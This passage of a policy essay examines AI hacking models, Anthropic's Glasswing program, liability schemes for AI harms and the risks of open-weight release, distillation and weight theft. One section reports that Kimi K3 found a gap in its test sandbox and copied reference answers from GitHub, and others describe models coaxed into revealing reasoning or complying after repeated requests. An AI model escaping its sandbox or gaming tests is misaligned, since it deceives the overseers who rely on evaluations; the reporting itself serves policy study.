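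Within weeks, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's (2026) *Project Glasswing* update of May 22. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. This time it explained its choice. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test is sensible, but it favors large organizations over small hospitals and town water companies, which are less able to protect themselves. On October 6 Anthropic announced that members would move to the Specialized Access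 tier, one of three in a standing program through which security professionals apply for access.

### Who was left out

Surprisingly, CISA, the federal agency that helps American banks, power plants and other critical operators defend themselves, had no access two weeks after the launch, although the NSA did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. It is unclear whether Anthropic passed the agency over or CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, was slow to ask.

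European banks also had no access at first. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported in early May that euro area finance ministers wanted the model for their banks, but the US government had so far refused. An opinion article for the think tank CEPA attributed the exclusion partly to Anthropic's fear of European fines and partly to the US government's declining trust in its allies. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission support in a letter from George Osborne, who runs its work with governments, according to Payment Expert (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos Preview in the June expansion, CPO Magazine reported.

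Small American banks depended on what the partners chose to tell them, and for almost six weeks a nondisclosure agreement kept the partners from telling them much. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic dropped the restriction in mid-May, at about the time Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to demand that it do so, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Gottheimer urged OpenAI to do the same in its access program. Many organizations run the same software, so a warning from one partner can protect thousands of others, but a nondisclosure agreement prevents most of that benefit.

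### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's, but it took about three weeks. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). Shortly before, the White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview.

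The two models differed more than those scores suggest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a harder simulation called Cooling Tower.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen tests into one scale. Most of them measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

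Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations reported serious flaws at a rate 262 percent above their 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If ordinary models can find most of the flaws, the organizations left out of Glasswing's early access could have done more for themselves than they realized, and they mainly lacked people and money.

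OpenAI took a more open approach than Anthropic. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and gave vetted defenders versions that refuse less (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). In June it let security vendors build the model into the products that protect their customers (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). This reaches small organizations that could never apply for access themselves. OpenAI's program also served as an accidental backup. OpenAI expanded it and began a patching initiative while the government's export controls kept two of Anthropic's models out of service, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*.

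SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on one test of exploit development by July. Models without effective safeguards were further behind. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 32 percent on the same benchmark in a British and American test that month, against 76 percent for the leading American models. But it did not refuse to help with attacks, and it completed the 32-step simulation once in ten attempts (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks in August because of its hacking ability. According to The Decoder, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Defenders had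 roughly that long to prepare, and a two-week delay added little time for repairs.

### Finding outran fixing

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and reported what it found to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures for this work, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
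|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The maintainers' pace had roughly doubled since the spring, but the backlog still tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Another 30,000 or so possible flaws were waiting for human review, because outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of 37,966.

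Companies repairing their own code did far better. Businesses using one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their paid staff knew the code and could release a fix without asking anyone.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, against 1,654 duplicates, and found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is unfair, since maintainers cannot fix what nobody has reported to them, and the ledger is narrower than the dashboard. Attacks could also be few because the repairs came in time. His complaint about wasted effort is stronger. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle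 In* (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

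Most of Anthropic's funding went to finding flaws, which was already the easy part. The credits pay for use of its own model, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. Its $4 million in donations is less than $800 per flaw it has reported. In August it added a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, but that fund also consists of Claude credits (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). Credits can help a maintainer write a patch, but they don't pay a volunteer to take a week off work to review it.

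### Public rules for early access

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, want public rules for choosing who gets early access, an approach they call Responsible Advanced Access. They give three reasons. No company can see every kind of critical system, so a developer choosing privately will overlook some. A firm with access gains an advantage over competitors without it, and those competitors can't tell whether the developer judged them unimportant or didn't know about them. And releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them makes everything more expensive.

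Their rules would settle who is eligible, what participants owe in return, who gets access first, who coordinates, and who sets and enforces the terms. Eligibility would depend on how much an organization's failure would harm the public. They leave mostly open who pays, but they regard the work as a public service that governments might eventually have to fund, as they have sometimes funded repairs before. Comcast runs the kind of network that would qualify, so its staff are arguing for their own employer's access. But they are right that outsiders had no way to contest Anthropic's choices.

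The case for common rules is stronger when several developers have the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI vet defenders separately, and a water company might be refused by both or never hear of either program. If developers shared one list of eligible organizations, any of them could give those organizations access on the first day. Developers would have to agree on the list beforehand, because three weeks is too short to negotiate one.

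### Superfund: any polluter can owe the whole bill

Glasswing depended on a company's goodwill, but governments can make a group of companies pay for a danger they share, as four older legal rules show.

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency can order the responsible parties to clean up a site, or it can do the work itself and bill them. Those parties include the site's present owner, its owner when the dumping happened, the companies that sent waste there and some of those that transported it. They are liable even if they were careful and the dumping was legal at the time. Their liability is usually joint and several, which means the government can collect the entire cost from any one of them, and that party can then sue the others for their shares.

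Some of the companies will have closed by then. The surviving companies normally have to pay what the closed ones would have owed, which is called the orphan share. Since 1996, the agency has reduced this burden for companies that agree to do the cleanup by giving up part of its own claim, up to a quarter of the projected cost of the work.

Courts can also divide cleanup costs if there is a reasonable basis for doing so. In Arvin, California, a chemical distributor polluted its own land and an adjoining plot it leased from two railroads, then went out of business. The trial judge multiplied the railroads' share of the land (19 percent) by their share of the time (45 percent) and of the chemicals (about two-thirds) to get about 6 percent. He raised this by half to allow for error and charged the railroads 9 percent of the costs. The Supreme Court upheld the division in *Burlington Northern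 v. United States* (2009), which left the government with nearly all of the orphan share.

The EPA credits responsible parties with about 70 percent of Superfund cleanups, which is a good record given that many of the polluters had vanished. But Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of RAND found in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992) that 88 percent of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went to legal and administrative costs.

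Superfund is an attractive model for AI because it pays for cleanup before anyone has to prove an injury. But it relies on records of who put what where. AI developers didn't write the flaws that their models find, so the closest equivalent to a polluter is the software vendor, which for open-source software may be a few volunteers. No American agency has a general power to repair private computers and charge someone for the work. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers, but it left the underlying flaw for the owners to fix.

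### Price-Anderson: every reactor pays for one accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to get private companies to build nuclear reactors that no insurer would fully cover. The operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. They pay no more than about $24.7 million per reactor each year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available is roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide what to do. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

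Nobody has drawn on the shared layer. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the cover for one site, so there is little evidence on whether payments for 95 reactors would arrive on time. The ceiling may also be far too low, since Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

The pool does give every operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, operators had an even better reason, because they feared that another accident would close the whole industry. That year they founded an institute to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a history of the institute.

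A similar pool for AI would need a unit to charge for. Reactors are unusually easy to count, but a company may run one model or forty versions of it, and the versions differ enormously in what they can do. Revenue or computing power would be a better basis than the number of models. The pool would also need a closed list of members. Anyone running a power reactor in the United States needs a federal license, but a developer needs no license to train a model. California's safety law identifies large developers partly by annual revenue, so a list is possible, but it would miss foreign developers and anyone running downloaded weights.

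Competition also makes sharing losses equally riskier for AI developers than for utilities, which seldom take each other's customers. Suppose six developers split a $12 billion loss equally after one of them rushes out an unsafe model. The careless developer pays $2 billion and keeps any customers it won by being first, while its rivals pay the other $10 billion. Making the developer at fault pay more would help, as would letting developers inspect each other.

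### Sindell: paying by market share

Judith Sindell sued drug companies because her mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage but that could cause cancer in daughters years later. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and she couldn't show whose pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let her sue anyway if the companies she sued had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

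The same court ruled in 1988 that no company has to cover a missing company's share, so a victim who sues companies with 90 percent of the market recovers 90 percent of the damages. The next year, New York's highest court used national market shares and made companies pay even if they could prove that they had not supplied the victim's mother, reasoning that they should pay for the overall risk they had created.

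Judges have seldom extended the rule beyond DES. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's court refused to apply it to handguns because guns are not interchangeable and their makers had not all marketed them in the same way. AI models look more like guns than DES. Two models may be equally able to break into a hospital's systems, but if one refuses nearly every request to do so, charging both developers by market share would punish the one that paid for safeguards. It is also unclear which market to measure, since most people use models for unrelated tasks such as writing emails, and nobody knows how much open-weight models are used.

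The rule would work fairly well when an attack clearly needed a capability that four or five models had and nobody can tell which one the attacker used. Developers with good logs could show that their models weren't involved, and those that couldn't show this would pay. This would correct the incentive Ramakrishnan noticed for developers to escape liability by making their models' use untraceable. But the rule applies only after someone has been hurt, so it doesn't help with systems that still need repair.

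### Oil spills: the customers' fund

When a tanker spills oil, its owner must pay for the damage even if the owner wasn't at fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must carry insurance for it. If that isn't enough, an international fund pays the rest. Companies that receive oil, mostly refiners, finance the fund. Each company in a member country that receives more than 150,000 tonnes a year by sea contributes in proportion to the amount. If these companies received 1.5 billion tonnes in total and the fund needed $60 million, they would owe four cents a tonne.

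The fund and the shipowner together pay up to roughly $280 million (203 million special drawing rights, a unit used by the International Monetary Fund). Countries that join a supplementary fund can claim up to about $1 billion (750 million special drawing rights). The original fund has around 120 member countries, though the United States has its own system. The original fund and its predecessor have dealt with more than 150 spills since 1978.

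The limits have sometimes been much too low. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the shipowner's insurer and the fund had about €172 million between them to cover more than €1 billion in damage. The fund at first paid claimants only 15 percent of their approved losses, to make sure it could treat them all equally.

Two of the fund's features would be useful for AI. It can pay when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, as long as the claimant proves that the oil came from a ship. Under a comparable AI fund, victims would have to show that an AI model caused the damage, but not which one. The fund also pays for reasonable measures to prevent a grave and imminent threat, even if no oil escapes, so it could be a precedent for funding urgent repairs.

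Choosing a unit to charge by is again difficult, though less so than with reactors. Ports can weigh oil, and cloud companies can measure the computing power they rent out. AI companies already bill business customers by the token, or fragment of text. A levy on either computing power or tokens would be easy to calculate, and customers who benefit from AI would pay it regardless of who was at fault, though it would miss people who run models on their own machines. The oil fund depends on governments to report who received how much oil, but no treaty obliges any government to report on AI.

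### The same loss under each rule

Suppose developers J, K, L and M have 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent of a market. M has gone out of business, but people still use its open weights. An attacker uses one of the four models to do $10 billion of damage, and nobody knows which model it was. Assume lawmakers have adapted each rule so that a developer owes something if it supplied a model with the capability. The nuclear version caps each developer's contribution at $2 billion, and the oil version has a fund with a limit of $8 billion.

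| Rule (sums in billions of dollars) | J | K | L | Customers | Victims' uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price-Anderson | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Market share | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oil fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Victims do best under the Superfund rule, because the surviving developers cover M's share. The rule is hard on L, which could in principle be billed for the full $10 billion and have to seek J's and K's shares from them. The nuclear rule is hardest on small developers relative to their size. Under the oil rule the developers pay nothing in this case, so they would have little reason to take care unless they also had to pay whenever someone identified their model.

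### Proposals for AI liability and insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout drew on the nuclear system to propose making frontier developers liable for AI catastrophes regardless of fault and exempting everyone else in the supply chain. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and press for better safeguards. In a second paper that year, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, he proposed that the government insure against disasters too large for any private insurer. It would charge each developer a fee based on its risk, as estimated in a survey of experts that rewards honest answers.

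Gabriel Weil, the law professor whose doubts about negligence law came up earlier, is less willing to cap what developers pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes using punitive damages in small accidents to make developers pay for the risk of large ones. Suppose that a release carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that the developer can afford and a 0.001 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that it can't. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million. Since the smaller accident would happen in only one release out of 100, the developer should pay an extra $1 billion when it does. Weil would also require more insurance for more dangerous models.

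American courts might not allow this. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A legislature could change the first rule more easily than the second, which comes from the Constitution.

Another objection is that insurers can't price AI risk without a history of losses, and some are trying to avoid covering it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had no loss history in 1957 either, and priced the risk by studying how accidents could happen. But they had only a few reactor designs to study, and those designs didn't change every few months. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Josephine Wolff's *Cyberinsurance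 Policy* (2022) describes how insurers struggled for years to work out which precautions reduced losses.

From December 9, 2026, a revised EU directive will make manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, including AI, that injures people or damages their property. Companies liable for the same damage will be jointly and severally liable. The victim must still show that each company's product was defective and contributed to the harm, so the directive doesn't help someone who can't tell which of four models an attacker used. A model that finds flaws when asked also may not count as defective.

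These proposals mainly cover payment after a disaster, but repairing flaws beforehand would cost far less. If each of the 4,458 open-source flaws in Anthropic's backlog took $10,000 of skilled work to fix, the total would be about $45 million, less than half of what Anthropic offered in credits for finding flaws. A small levy on the largest developers could raise that without anyone having to decide which model found which flaw. Money would not solve everything, because often only two or three people know a project well enough to approve a change. But the levy could pay them to do this during working hours, and pay someone else to remove the duplicates first.

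## When copies are out of the developer's reach

Repairs matter most when nobody can withdraw the capability that makes them necessary. In August 2026 the research firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a system that should have had no internet connection but blocked only incoming traffic. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the model found the gap, looked up the test's reference solutions on GitHub and used them as its answers, all without breaking into anything.

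OpenAI's models did worse things during tests that summer, but OpenAI could retrain them or shut them down. Moonshot can do that only with the copies of Kimi K3 on its own servers. People who have already downloaded the model keep the version that cheats, and Moonshot couldn't comply if a regulator ordered it to fix those copies.

A developer can lose control of a capability when it publishes a model's weights, when another firm distills the model, or when someone steals the weights. The table shows who can still act in each case.

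| Party | Released weights | Distilled model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test before release, and warn people afterward | Detect and block the copying | Protect the weights, notice a theft and warn people |
| Firm that adapts or copies the model | Keep or add safeguards in its own version | Test and safeguard the new model, as its developer | Refuse to use the weights, and report them |
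| Hosting sites | Remove the files or restrict who downloads them | The same, if the firm publishes its weights | Remove the files, if the thief publishes them |
| Cloud providers | Cut off customers who misuse a copy | The same | The same, if they can recognize the model |
| Owners of exposed systems | Repair | Repair | Repair, probably without a warning |

### Released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous answers, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can usually train that away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied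 after a few more requests.

Open models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Copies of published weights multiply within days. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By September 2, users had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and a smaller version about 441,000 times, and outsiders had published compressed copies. At four bits each, the full model's 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes. That fits on one server with eight ordinary AI chips, so an attacker may not need a cloud provider.

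### How much time restraint buys

Defenders have time to prepare until an open-weight model matches the closed model that alarmed them. Epoch AI estimated this lag for general ability by comparing the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier closed models. AISI measured the lag for hacking, as did Lee and Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published the week of the cryptography announcements.

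| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 for the best American one (Amazon's Ergo) |

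The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the date of an estimate matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the same weights were 93 days behind a month later.

These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't practice on. An average can also hide a gap in the most dangerous capabilities. The Decoder reported that in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model gained full control of its target in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. All these lags are also measured from when a closed model goes on sale, and its developer may have had it privately for months before that.

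Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model for hacking in October was GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. If the scale is right, defenders had more than six months before anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some of the scale's scores are based on only a few tests.

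Defenders would have had part of that time even if Anthropic had sold access to the model. Suppose open-weight developers would reach a capability seven months after the finder without copying, but could copy it four months after any company starts selling access. If the finder waits *t* months before selling access, open copies appear after 7 months or *t* + 4 months, whichever is sooner. They appear in month 4 if the finder doesn't wait and in month 7 if it waits three months, but waiting longer than that doesn't delay them further.

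The result is worse if a rival sells a comparable model after a little over two weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Copiers can then use the rival's model, and open copies appear after about four and a half months. The finder's restraint delays those copies by about two weeks, however long it lasts.

### Distillation, and the alliance against it

A firm that distills a model becomes the developer of a new one. Under the default rule, the firm should test the new model and add safeguards, but the original developer has no say in whether it does.

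The original developer can try to stop the copying, but it may be hard to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an average of roughly 670 exchanges each, a single account could pass for a busy customer. Refusing dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that also help an attacker.

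Developers therefore concentrate on hiding the reasoning a model does before it answers, because that reasoning is especially useful for training another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had manipulated the company's models into revealing this reasoning since early July. OpenAI says that in its own tests, new defenses cut the success rate of such attacks from 54 percent to 0.2 percent. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a fall in harvested data of around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond.

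Even if those figures are right, copiers can get a model's outputs without querying it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that foreign firms buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Safeguards on the model can't retrieve logs that have already been sold.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying and identify who is behind it. Uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared, according to a Bloomberg report on this effort that Hindustan Times carried in April 2026 as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials had estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, but the three companies had not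 shown how much Chinese progress depended on it.

The cooperation protects both safety and the companies' market position, but their rules fit the commercial motive better. Their terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A firm that distilled Claude would break Anthropic's terms even if it added excellent safeguards and kept the weights private. Training an equally dangerous model from scratch and publishing its weights would not break them, although attackers could strip that model's safeguards as easily as those of a published distilled model.

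Slowing copying still improves safety because it gives defenders more time. In the example above, defenses that lengthened copying from four months to six would give them up to two more months. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider a broader measure, restricting open releases tied to unauthorized distillation. If safety were the main purpose, it would make more sense to restrict models based on what they can do, regardless of whose outputs they learned from. China denies the allegations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers.

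### Theft

A thief who takes the weights of an unreleased model gets the capability immediately. The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had shared the weights with researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating.

That leak was at least public. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so outsiders could not test the copy or estimate when attacks might begin. Perhaps only the developer would know about the theft, and even the developer might not notice it. California's reporting rule wouldn't help unless the theft led to injury or death.

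Most of what the developer can do comes before the theft. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, which would give security staff a chance to notice. After a theft, the developer could give cloud companies a way to recognize the model, but these companies seldom inspect what customers run, and a thief with a few servers of their own could avoid them.

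### Firms that modify, host or rent

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the clearest rule for when responsibility moves to a firm that changes someone else's model. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original is in the class that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, the firm takes on the duties for that class, including assessing and reducing the risk. When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach that threshold.

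Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm that modified it would have to use about 1.9 × 10²⁴ more to become responsible as its provider. The rule is based on computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, and it spares small companies that adapt a model for their own customers. But removing a model's refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so a firm could make the model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

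Further training can also add skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to additional training. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were public, another firm with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same. A regulator who knew whether that firm had used more than a third of the original computing power would still know little about how well the resulting model could hack.

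Hosting sites and cloud providers mostly set their own terms. Hugging Face can remove or restrict models, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on abusive posts. Such measures make a model harder to find but don't affect the copies people already have. Amazon's cloud division forbids customers to use its services to attack other computers and may investigate suspected violations, but its policy doesn't require it to look for them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

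A company that runs an open model for paying customers can use filters, logs and bans to supervise it almost as closely as the original developer could. Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 makes some use of this by requiring certain companies to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. As noze explains, the requirement applies if a company and its affiliates have annual revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, and exempts the small hosts that an attacker would be more likely to choose. It also doesn't apply to the smaller version of the model, which users downloaded almost five times as often.

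### The case for open release

There are good arguments for open release. AISI points out that an organization can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. That last advantage became obvious in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would also have helped the European banks that had to wait for access to Mythos Preview.

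Anyone can also test an open model without asking its developer. CAISI, the US government's testing center, assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release. Outsiders can't test a model as thoroughly if its developer keeps it to itself.

The best practical example is the attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted AI help to investigate the break-in, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests as if it were the attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in the argument. In the same article, Papadatos called this overstated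 and argued that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities." He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The evidence on speed favors Papadatos so far. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model could find the same flaws, but users would still have to wait for the update. Firefox's developers could shorten that wait by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them, but many slower organizations could not.

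Open release is most beneficial when attackers already have similar models, because it then mainly helps defenders who have been denied access to them. The risk of harm is greatest when the released model is the first of its kind. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that powerful hacking skills had already spread too far to contain. The later test of Kimi K3 suggests that this conclusion was premature for the hardest attacks.

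### Developers outside the agreements

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models. None of these developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or signed the White House Accord, but some have made other safety commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and MiniMax joined later. By December 2025, METR had found frameworks from twelve companies, but not from either of these two. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments to create safety teams and test their models for dangers, but these commitments set no capability thresholds.

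The mismatch with American practice was visible by mid-2025. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, makes this comparison. General benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score suggests. CFG proposed a common scale on which stronger evidence of safety would allow a more open release.

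Z.ai came closer to this in August 2026. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and delayed releasing the weights, though only by 11 days according to noze's dates. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. Z.ai argued that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, but admitted that it could not control the model after release.

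American rules do little to change this. The White House's voluntary review of new models appears to leave out open weights altogether (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), so it would miss the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Some people think the omission helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval.

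The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with foreign contributors, is the fullest recent statement from China on dividing responsibility. It proposes assigning responsibility according to who actually controls the models, interfaces, permissions and settings in which people use them. Developers would release open models in phases, depending on each model's abilities and risk of misuse, and records would be kept of later use and redistribution. For agents, which act on a user's behalf, the report recommends clear limits on permissions, human confirmation of high-impact actions, and ways to stop an agent and undo what it did. Only about a third of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability.

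The proposal works well for companies that host a model or build agents with it, because they keep control, but poorly for private copies, because nobody can record what happens on someone else's server. Like any rule based on control, it also gives developers an incentive to give up control. The report is not binding, and its listed contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

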